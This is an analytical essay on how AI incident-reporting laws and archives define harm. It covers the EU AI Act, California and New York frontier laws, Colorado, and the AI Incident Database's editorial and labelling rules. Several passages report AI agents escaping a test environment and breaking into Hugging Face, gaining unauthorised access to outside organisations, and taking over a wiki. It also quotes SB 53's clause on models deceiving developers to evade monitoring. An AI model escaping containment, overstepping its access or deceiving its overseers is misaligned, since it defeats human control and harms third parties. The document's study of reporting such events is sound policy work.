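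Many harms to fairness and wellbeing involve no malfunction, so this difference could matter as much as the list of harms. Even a biased recruitment system is a doubtful case, since its provider might say it ranked candidates as designed. The Commission evidently considers such a system reportable, because it includes one among its examples, but the draft does not explain what the deviation was.

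Reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and up to 10 if somebody has died. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests across several EU countries. A large enough case of discrimination could therefore have to be reported sooner than a death.

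Companies probably do not have to meet any of these deadlines yet. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, and an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Act's duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The article therefore presumably has little to apply to before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which invited comments until 7 November 2025, had given August 2026 as the starting date, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The narrow reading of the rights clause comes from a draft, and the final wording could differ.

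### Where only harms to rights need reporting

For some AI systems, Article 73 of the AI Act limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights, to avoid duplicating existing reports. Banks and operators of power and water networks already have to tell the authorities about serious disruptions under other EU laws, and makers of medical devices already report injuries.

In one of the European Commission's examples, a system decides which districts lose electricity during a shortage. If it uses a stand-in for household income and keeps cutting off poorer areas, its provider should report discrimination under the AI Act. In another example, a system ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that happens to track each neighbourhood's ethnic makeup, so some groups wait longer for safe water. In a third, a system guesses people's genetic conditions from their pharmacy purchases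 and raises their insurance premiums.

An archive of these reports would be narrow in an unusual way, because it would include unfairness but leave out injuries. That fits the argument that society already has people watching for physical harm and needs someone to watch for other harms. But like any divided record, it would separate related harms. If one flaw in diagnostic software caused both injuries and discrimination, they would go into different sets of reports. The Commission has promised to explain later how the AI Act fits with other reporting laws.

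The Act leaves cars and aircraft entirely to their own safety laws, so Article 73 does not apply to AI systems built into them, even for violations of rights.

Article 73 also makes the provider responsible for reporting. An employer or bank that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. The rejected applicant or borrower has no role in this procedure. When the national authority receives a report about rights, it must pass it on to the public bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality regulator, so the report at least reaches people who can recognise discrimination.

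### California and New York: catastrophe first

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, concerns the companies that train the largest AI models. It calls these frontier models and defines them by the amount of computation used in training, which must exceed 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

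- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

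A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

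The list does not include discrimination, wrongful accusation or psychological harm. If a frontier model wrongly denied benefits to a million people because of their ethnicity, California would not class that as a critical safety incident unless it also led to one of the listed harms.

The definition leaves out many physical harms as well. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls short of the catastrophic threshold, and that hundreds of deaths might too if they happened separately rather than arising from a "single incident". A cyberattack of any size does not count as a catastrophic risk if a person directed the model to carry it out. A single death is enough under the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control, but only if the theft or loss of control caused it.

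Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm, partly because of a political compromise. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, and one change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. An earlier version therefore covered more close calls.

The narrow scope makes more sense given that the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An emergency office can act on a model that is helping to build a weapon, but it has no obvious response to a biased recruitment tool. Developers have 15 days to notify the office, and 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will learn little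 from them beyond the anonymised summary that the office must publish each year, starting in 2027.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe its definition of an incident as essentially the same as California's, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law with the same deadline and starting date. New York should receive reports sooner than California does, but they will cover much the same incidents and will not include harms to fairness.

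### Colorado: discrimination only

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, deals with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic such as race, age or disability. The law as passed covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, credit and essential government services. A business that used such a system and discovered that it had caused this kind of discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Developers had a similar duty, which also applied if their system was reasonably likely to have caused discrimination.

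This record is narrow in the same way as California's, but it covers a different harm. It has no minimum number of victims, so discrimination against one applicant is enough. But the discrimination must be unlawful and the company must discover it, so, as in Europe, the record can miss cases at businesses that never compare their results across groups.

Colorado legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to draft a duty to report discrimination than as a guide to what companies in the state must do now.

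### Five events under each definition

The five events below show how the definitions differ. No authority has ruled on them, so the answers are based on the texts as written and, in the EU column, also on the Commission's draft guidance.

| Event | OECD | EU serious incident | California and New York | Colorado, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Serious incident | Fits the definition, but cars fall outside Article 73 | No, unless a developer lost control of a frontier model | No |
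| A benefits system wrongly rejects people from one ethnic group | Incident, and serious if the violation of rights is | Yes, if it significantly affects rights on a large scale | No | Probably, if the discrimination is unlawful |
| A user dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Fits the definition if the chatbot was a cause, but Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems | Probably not | No |
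| A deepfake shows a politician saying something false before an election | Incident if it did harm, otherwise a hazard | Probably not | No | No |
| A model takes an unauthorised action that harms nobody | Hazard, if harm could plausibly have followed | Not on a literal reading | Only if the deception clause applies | No |

The crash is the least controversial harm in the table, yet none of the four American and European texts would normally require anyone to report it, mostly because other laws cover cars. An archive compiled only from reports under AI laws would miss one of the clearest examples of physical harm from AI.

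The main difficulty in the chatbot case is causation. The European Commission would treat an incident as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened in the same form without it, which is close to the AI Incident Database's test for whether a system is implicated. That is hard to establish for a suicide, which usually has several causes. What the chatbot did would also matter, because encouraging a user to die would count as unexpected behaviour, but failing to notice that a user was in danger might not. In California, one death could be enough if a developer had lost control of a frontier model, but a bad answer in an ordinary conversation hardly seems to count as losing control.

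The deepfake falls outside the EU's definition for several reasons. The OECD's list includes harm to communities, and its notes mention misinformation and democratic processes, but the EU's list includes none of these. The Commission gives the functioning of democratic institutions as an example of a collective interest, but only in its explanation of widespread infringements, which must already be serious incidents for Article 73 to apply. The software that made the video probably did what its user wanted, so there may have been no deviation to report.

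If the rights clause in Article 3(49) is read literally, one unlawful refusal by the benefits system would be enough, but under the Commission's reading the provider would need to find a large number of them. A record based on the literal reading would therefore consist largely of individual complaints, whereas the Commission's reading would limit it to large-scale failures.

### A dangerous event with no listed harm

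An event much like the one in the last row soon happened in real life. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most powerful models, and lawyers have since disagreed about whether it was required to.

The relevant duty was in Article 55, not Article 73. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Digital Omnibus's postponement for high-risk systems does not help these providers, and the AI Office has had powers to enforce their duties since 2 August, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

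Fischer and Presta conclude that the list of harms in Article 3(49) arguably does not cover the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, critical infrastructure kept working, and they see no infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents for general-purpose models, but the guidelines are not binding. By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be.

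There is also an argument about whether the AI Act applies to these models, which were still being tested. The Act exempts research, development and testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, quotes Barry Scannell, a law firm partner, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

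Scannell's objection is good if the exemption is meant to let companies experiment without paperwork, but it is less convincing once the experiment has reached other people's computers. The AI Office has so far sent the two companies requests for information, and had not announced a finding against either when Euronews published its report in October.

OpenAI's conduct in other cases did not settle the threshold. The company also filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki, though Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that this event did not obviously meet the legal definition either. OpenAI had recently promised to disclose more, and Hennis thinks a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also makes reporting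 easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI filed no formal report for a third event, RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. When the threshold is this unclear, what enters the official record depends partly on a company's concern for its image at the time.

All these difficulties arise under a definition that covers many kinds of harm. Its weakness is that it requires a listed harm to have already happened. Adding more kinds of harm would not make it cover a case where a model breaks into another company's systems and leaves before doing damage.

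The OECD's category of hazards would cover such a case. Hennis found that the Code of Practice mentions near misses in three places, as something companies should consider when they assess risks or update their safety documents. But the duty to report covers only serious incidents, so a company can carefully track its near misses without telling anyone.

Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in also fell below their state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition used in California, New York and Illinois. GovAI recommends that legislators require companies to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use.

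The usual objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. AI agents take unauthorised actions fairly often in tests, and reporting each one would create the problem the Commission feared with minor infringements of rights. A reporting threshold could solve much of this problem. California's deception clause is a possible model because it requires evidence of a materially higher risk, but not an injury. However, it covers only catastrophic risk, so a rule meant to give early warning of discrimination would need a different threshold.

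## Hard cases at the boundary

The editors of a private archive have no regulator to set a threshold for them, so they write their own rules and apply them to one news story at a time. In the AI Incident Database's October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor turn the decision into five questions:

- Is there a specific event, or a series of events that an editor can trace?
- Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but a source has to establish that AI played a part.
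- Did the system help to cause what happened?
- Did harm or a credible near harm follow, beyond ordinary inconvenience, to someone or something the editor can name?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

All five answers have to be yes. The guide's list of harms covers physical danger and injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damage to property or reputation, interference with civil liberties, harm to institutions or politics, and environmental damage. Discrimination is covered by a separate rule on algorithmic decisions, though the list does not name it. Under that rule, a policy concern becomes an incident once an identifiable person or group has received a consequential decision, such as a refusal, a ranking or an investigation.

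Editors normally leave out forecasts, general criticism of a product, errors confined to tests or private drafts, unexploited security weaknesses, routine downtime, and statistics that nobody can trace to particular events. They also leave out stories in which AI is only incidental. For example, if a company collects staff data for an AI project and leaks it through poor access controls, the AI did not cause the leak. An editor can still include any of these kinds of story when a source documents a concrete event that passes the test.

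A self-driving bus that hits a stone wall easily qualifies as an incident, because a reporter can name the day, the bus and the wall. For harms to fairness and wellbeing, one of the qualifying questions is often hard to answer, and which one varies by case.

### An event without a start date

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because an algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Some parents had only left a signature off a contract. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The scandal clearly caused harm, but it is hard to say when that harm began.

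The AI Incident Database dates *Incident 101* to 1 September 2018, but the press reports attached to it give earlier dates. Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021) dates the accusations from 2013 and counts 26,000 innocent families. A Politico article describes a student, Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance from 2008 onwards. The database's date probably reflects when the scandal became public, which was in 2018 according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

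Under the current guide, editors should instead date a harm that went on for years from when it first occurred, such as the earliest documented discriminatory decision, and use the date of publicity only if they cannot find one. That would move the entry back by at least five years, but the exact year is unclear because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, nobody knows precisely when the algorithm entered the process. Amnesty International also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings. Leysner's letter may therefore have had nothing to do with AI, in which case it is evidence of the scandal but not of the AI incident.

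The incident also has no clear end, because children were still in foster care and families still in debt long after the accusations. It is not obvious which events belong together, either. Two of the six reports attached to the entry are mainly about a welfare algorithm that a consulting firm built for the city of Rotterdam, which was not part of the national childcare scheme.

One wrong date has little effect on a chart of incidents by year, but if unfair decisions usually come to light years later, the chart will make the most recent years look fairer than they were. The same problem also seems to affect the record of OXREC, a system for predicting reoffending. The Dutch probation service suspended it after an official investigation found errors that had affected its assessments since 2018. The OECD monitor's entry, *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026),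 is dated February 2026, so eight years of faulty assessments appear as one event in the month of their discovery.

The victims in the OXREC case are also hard to identify. The investigation found OXREC's assessments discriminatory, but the errors made it underestimate risk, which would normally help the offender. An editor would need to know whose scores were wrong, in which direction, and what judges did with them.

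### A system that harms people by working

By 2022 the AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but its editors had not accepted any of them as incidents. McGregor and colleagues explained that they were waiting for a known case in which the software had misidentified a Palestinian, after which all the reports could go into a new entry.

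Waiting for a mistake gave the editors an objective rule, but it meant assuming that a system does no harm as long as it recognises everyone correctly. McGregor and colleagues saw this problem, but they hesitated to say instead that the system's very existence affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. If soldiers would run the checkpoint anyway, removing the cameras might leave much of the harm in place, and the case might fail the requirement that the harm depend on AI.

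That objection works for some harms at a checkpoint, such as delay and humiliation, but less well for surveillance. The cameras may shorten the delay, since a 2019 NPR report described Palestinians passing through in seconds. But OECD's *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022) describes a facial recognition app for which soldiers in the West Bank had to collect the photographs and personal data of at least 50 Palestinians per shift, including children and elderly people. This harm depends on AI because a soldier with a paper list could not match a stranger's face against thousands of others.

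A system can face a charge of discrimination even if it is accurate. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* reports on Red Wolf, a system that witnesses first encountered in 2022 at a checkpoint in Hebron. Palestinians are the only residents of that part of the city who have to use such checkpoints, and the system's databases contain only Palestinians, so it would single them out even if it made no errors.

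The AI Incident Database later adopted this view, apparently quite soon, judging by the number of its entry on Blue Wolf, *Incident 368*. The entry's summary describes the harm as the monitoring of Palestinians and doesn't mention a wrong match. Khoa Lam, who wrote the 2022 paper with two others, edited the entry, and its ten sources include the NPR report on checkpoints.

A later case in Gaza would have met the original condition. On 19 November 2023, soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint, allegedly because facial recognition had misidentified him. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 659*, the editors list Abu Toha among those harmed, but they also list privacy and the people whose faces the system scanned, so they did not treat the alleged misidentification as the only harm.

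The 2026 guide formally allows editors to name privacy as a harmed interest when an incident itself intrudes on it. This risks turning every camera network with facial recognition into an incident. To limit this, Atherton and McGregor ask whether a source describes a bounded deployment with traceable decisions or transactions. A report of soldiers photographing 50 people per shift would pass this test, but a city's announcement that it has bought such cameras would probably fail. The test is sensible, but it depends on insiders describing the system, as former soldiers did with Blue Wolf, so a more secretive programme could do the same harm and stay out of the database.

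### Why the database added issues

The checkpoint reports were one reason for creating the issue category. Before that, editors could only accept a report as an incident or reject it. They would have had to stretch the idea of an event to accept the checkpoint reports, but rejecting them would have hidden a serious risk. As issues, the reports could remain searchable until an event occurred.

McGregor and colleagues gave some simpler examples when they announced the change. One was a news story about Chinese software that could reportedly press criminal charges "with 97% accuracy", which, if true, means about three mistakes in every hundred cases. The editors considered a harmful event inevitable but had no example of one, so they did not count the story as an incident.

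McGregor and colleagues borrowed the idea of two tiers from computer security and aviation. In computer security, the theft of data from a server is an event, while a flaw discovered in the server's software is a risk, which engineers can fix before anything is stolen. Under American aviation law, operators must always report accidents, but reporting a lesser incident is voluntary unless an authority requires it. McGregor and colleagues expected AI law to develop a similar division, with each country drawing the line in a different place. They also thought that a lower tier would encourage companies to disclose problems. A company could do so without conceding that the problem was an incident, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and settle the classification afterwards.

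The two tiers do not treat all harms alike. According to McGregor and colleagues, the choice between incident and issue usually depends on whether anyone alleges that harm has occurred. A person with a broken leg can easily allege harm, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot, so the first evidence of bias often comes from researchers who compare groups. Under the 2026 guide, such evidence counts as an issue if it is a statistical disparity with no identifiable events behind it.

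On a strict reading, the finding that five companies' speech recognition systems made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers would count as an issue rather than an incident. The disparity is real, but researchers found it in tests, and no speaker in those tests missed an appointment or lost a job because of the errors. Separating tests from events is reasonable, but anyone who counts only incidents will miss a kind of evidence we depend on to know about unfairness.

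### Harm spread over a society

Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, studied what YouTube recommended to 361 American users around the 2020 presidential election. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and asked them how strongly they believed claims of election fraud. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the recommendations shown, then logged in to their own account and opened a video the researchers had picked at random from a list.

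From there, participants clicked through 20 videos under a fixed rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. They could not choose videos by interest, so any difference in their recommendations had to come largely from the data YouTube already had on their accounts.

*YouTube More Likely to Direct Election Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the participants most sceptical of the election result were recommended about 12 videos on election fraud, and the least sceptical about 4. Each participant saw about 410 recommendations, so the most sceptical group received three times as many of these videos, but they made up only about 3% of that group's recommendations. Some of the extra videos endorsed the false claims and others reported them neutrally.

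The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348* rests entirely on this study. Its three sources are the paper, the university's page about it and a news article. The editors list YouTube users who were sceptical of the election result as the harmed party. This is surprising, because these users received videos on a subject that interested them, and the study did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Bisbee and colleagues suggest only that the videos may have maintained or increased people's interest. They have no reason to think that any participant joined the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021.

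The more natural victim is the country, where many people refused to accept a legitimate result. Paeth and colleagues lean towards this reading and acknowledge that it assumes polarising political content online harms a society in itself. They consider cases like this among the most pressing to identify and the hardest to analyse. A reader who rejects the assumption would find no incident to record, because eight extra videos do not obviously injure the person who sees them.

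In 2024 the database's policy was to index such cases. Under the stricter 2026 guide, an aggregate study that finds a pattern but no particular events is classified as an issue. An editor applying that rule would probably classify the YouTube study as an issue, although one could argue that a known platform, a six-week period and a log of every recommendation make the episode traceable enough to count as an incident. The stricter rule seems better here. Classified as an issue, the study is still good evidence of how a recommendation system behaved, and the editor doesn't have to declare its participants victims.

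### Did the chatbot cause it?

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from the people who loved him and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI responded in a November court filing that the death was a tragedy "not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI also pointed to "misuse" of the chatbot, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's case summary, *USA*.

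An editor only has to decide whether the alleged harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system. The editor does not have to decide who is right.

OpenAI's answers carry different weight under that test. Misuse may matter a great deal in court, but it would not keep the case out of the database, which includes deliberate misuse. Earlier suicidal thoughts bear on causation, since they make it more likely that the death would have happened anyway. But they do not settle it, because a person already at risk can be the one whom a bad conversation harms most. The 100 referrals count in the chatbot's favour, but the rest of what it wrote also matters.

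The words "in substantially the same way" make the test easier to pass than it first appears. An editor could consider a chatbot implicated in a death if it affected the circumstances, even if it did not affect whether the death happened. That is a low standard for such a grave allegation, but it is acceptable in an archive of allegations, provided that nobody quotes the entries as a count of deaths that chatbots caused.

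The courts have not given editors an answer they could adopt. In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco ordered that a group of suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The decision was procedural, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg ruled the related state case would not resolve all the claims. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had caused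 a death. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some claimants are alive and have no bodily injury. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) describes people who say that ChatGPT induced delusions that led to involuntary hospitalization, debt or damaged professional reputations. An editor cannot observe a delusion but can record the date of a hospital admission or the amount of a debt, which makes the harm easier to document. These consequences also lengthen the causal chain, because the editor has to link the conversations to the delusion and then the delusion to the debt.

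More information would help only up to a point. OpenAI has the complete record of Raine's conversations and can establish every word the chatbot wrote, but nobody has a record of what would have happened without the chatbot. Paeth and colleagues regard this as a permanent limit on incident reporting that would remain even if the law required companies to hand over everything.

### Inconvenience and harm

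The guide treats an outage of a popular chatbot as outside the database's scope, even if thousands of people complain within minutes. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against using scale as a substitute for harm. The outage becomes an incident if it interrupts emergency care or causes a material financial loss.

The editors' guide also mentions a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. This affects far fewer people and may last only a minute, but the editors would normally admit it because obstructing emergency services is a serious consequence even if the patient turns out to be fine. They look for a documented effect that matters beyond the malfunction itself.

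An incident does not have to have a severe effect. An unjustified account suspension may qualify, and so may brief damage to someone's reputation. The classification can depend on whether anyone relied on the system. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent, it is an incident when a lawyer files it in court, even if the lawyer later corrects the filing, but not when the lawyer deletes it from a draft. A wrong answer that nobody acts on is usually an issue or a product error.

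Small unfairnesses fit this scheme badly. When speech recognition garbles a sentence, the speaker has to repeat it, which is ordinary friction. If the software garbles one group's speech twice as often, the harm is that it works worse for that group than for others, even though each member still experiences only friction. Adding up these cases would seem to break the rule about scale, but they differ from the outage, which affects all customers alike.

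The guide does not directly address this difference. An editor can work around the gap by finding one consequential case, such as a patient whose dictated message reached a clinic with the wrong dose. That entry would be sound, but it would record a medical error and might not mention the unequal service behind it. Editors could also treat a large and lasting difference in service as a consequence in itself. The European Commission's draft guidance comes close to this for rights violations, since large scale is one of the factors that make an infringement reportable.

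### One wrong or thousands

The AI Incident Database lists the Dutch childcare benefits scandal under one incident number, although it involved some 26,000 families. Crashes often get separate numbers, even when they involve the same car model and driving system. A simple count of incidents therefore gives one crash as much weight as the whole scandal.

Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between grouping all the victims under one event and treating each family's case as an incident. Separate entries would preserve what happened to each family, but no team of editors could write 26,000 of them. The database's main compromise is the variant, which lets editors file a repeat under the existing incident. When editors do not know which system was involved, the guide recommends a looser link between related incidents.

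In their 2022 paper, McGregor and colleagues also proposed a numbering scheme for variants. AIID:1.2 would mean the second variant of incident 1 in the AI Incident Database, and a national archive could put its own code in front. Variants do not need a report from outside the database, and this lower standard of proof could help people whose treatment no newspaper would cover. McGregor and colleagues also thought that a large collection of inputs that had led to harm could become a safety test for later systems.

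Under a separate rule for campaigns, editors can record a whole operation as one incident if one group uses the same tools for a single purpose. They can also give part of the operation its own number if that part has a date, victim or consequence that someone might want to look up. For example, the database has one entry for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The guide forbids creating a number for every post or image just to increase the number of entries.

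An invented example shows how much depends on these rules. Suppose that an archive learns of the following events in one year:

- A benefits system wrongly accuses 1,000 families of fraud, and one of them loses its children to foster care.
- A propaganda campaign publishes 40 fake videos, one of which leads the woman it depicts to complain to the police.
- Automated cars crash five times. Two of the crashes involve the same fault in the same model.

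| Counting rule | Benefits | Videos | Crashes | Total | Benefits as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number per episode, with repeats as variants | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 17% |
| The same, plus a number for each part that stands out | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 25% |
| One number per family, video or crash | 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 1,045 | 96% |

Depending on how the same events are counted, crashes could make up two-thirds of AI incidents or half of one per cent. Both figures would be accurate, but either would mislead a reader who did not know the counting rule. Publishing the number of people affected beside each entry would help, although that number is often unknown.

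The suits against OpenAI pose the same problem with real people. An editor could treat most of them as variants, because they concern one company's chatbot and allege similar harms, or number them separately, because each death has its own date and family and the guide allows separate numbers where grouping would hide distinct people or circumstances. In the coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the court numbered the proceeding as a whole 5431 and let each suit keep its existing case number, so a lawyer can count one proceeding or a dozen claims and make clear which. The court also temporarily set aside one further suit, which may be why press reports disagree about whether there are 12 or 13.

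### What crashes have in common with these cases

Causation and counting are difficult for physical injuries too. When a car with driver assistance hits a lorry, the software may have misread the road, the driver may have stopped paying attention, or both. The AI Incident Database includes Tesla cases with different technical causes, such as sudden braking on a motorway and a car that misidentified the moon as a yellow traffic light. Paeth and colleagues note that many reports lack the technical detail to distinguish one crash from another. Editors sometimes group road deaths in a single entry, much as they grouped the Dutch families. For example, one entry covers an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

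Physical and non-physical cases also share the problem of where to set the threshold for inconvenience, as the robotaxi case shows. Near harm is fairly easy to recognise in physical cases, such as when a car stops a metre short of a pedestrian, but it is harder to define for harms such as humiliation.

Deciding when an incident occurred is mostly a problem for fairness harms. A crash happens at a particular moment and people notice it, but a discriminatory rule can operate for years before anyone compares its results across groups, and by then the system may have changed several times.

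Two of the difficulties rarely arise with physical injury. A car with faulty brakes injures nobody until the brakes fail, so an editor can treat the fault as an issue and the crash as an incident. Surveillance can harm people while the system works properly, with no later event to separate the incident from the issue. Physical injury also has individual victims, even when thousands of people are hurt, but unequal service may be visible only across a group, and damage to public debate may have no individual victim an editor could name.

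Editors may not know whether a harm to wellbeing occurred. Paeth and colleagues found it inherently difficult to tell whether an intangible harm had definitely happened or only might have.

An incident record limited to physical injuries would avoid disputes over surveillance, unequal service and distress. Its editors would still have to decide whether the software caused each crash, and whether to count a dozen similar deaths as one incident or twelve.

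## Whether people label these harms consistently

People can filter a broad record by kind of harm only if its labels are reliable. Several teams have measured agreement between labellers and found that they agree fairly well on the kind of harm but much less on its severity. However, most of the published scores combine injuries with harms to fairness and wellbeing.

### How CSET identifies a harm

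CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the AI Incident Database's harm taxonomy, based its method on about 100 incidents that its staff labelled over a year. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out the resulting framework, which other organisations can adapt. An event counts as AI harm only if it has four elements:

- an entity, which can be a person, a group, an organisation, a place or a thing
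- a harm that the entity experienced or could have experienced
- a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour
- an AI system

In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so the AI was not directly linked to the crash. For decades American doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race and understated the risk to Black patients. The formula probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people, but the case does not count because CSET's definition of AI excludes fixed statistical formulas.

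Annotators next decide whether the harm is tangible or intangible. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both the tangible harm of families' debts and the intangible harm of unequal treatment of immigrant families.

The last step separates harm that occurred from harm that might have occurred. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way just in time, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue.

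CSET distinguishes actual harm from possible harm only when the harm is tangible, partly because news reports often lack the detail to do so for intangible harm. A count of its discrimination labels can therefore include both cases where a system treated people unfairly and cases where it might have done so.

Tangible harm also requires a particular victim whom somebody could in principle identify, while intangible harm requires only a describable group. One such group is people with names common among Black Americans, because searches for those names brought up more Google adverts for criminal record checks.

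### What CSET changed after the first 100 incidents

CSET's original taxonomy, from 2021, used a single severity scale for every kind of harm. "Moderate" could mean that someone was injured or that civil liberties were materially affected, and "severe" could mean a few deaths or a significant disruption of civil liberties across a region. Annotators also had to say whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred. They chose "unclear" for 44 incidents and found that harm had occurred in 41, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

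The current edition has no overall severity score and divides the decision into smaller questions. The form on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page has questions about whether there was loss, damage or injury, whether an AI system was involved, whether the technology can be clearly linked to the outcome, and whether there is an identifiable victim. Annotators can usually answer yes, no or maybe. They assess intangible harm separately, and may record discrimination only on clear evidence. They also count deaths and injuries, with a scraped elbow and a lost limb each counting as one injury.

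One aim of these changes was to make annotators' answers more alike. Narrowing the range of intangible harms probably helped too. The current edition covers only three kinds: harmful content such as misinformation and hate speech, different treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these partly because annotators could judge them with enough certainty. They left out privacy and psychological harm, although annotators had applied the earlier edition's psychological label to 18 of the 100 incidents. Leaving these harms out avoids disagreement about them, but it makes the current labels of little help to people looking for harms to wellbeing.

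Two annotators label each incident independently, colleagues review the labels, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate differences between annotators, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

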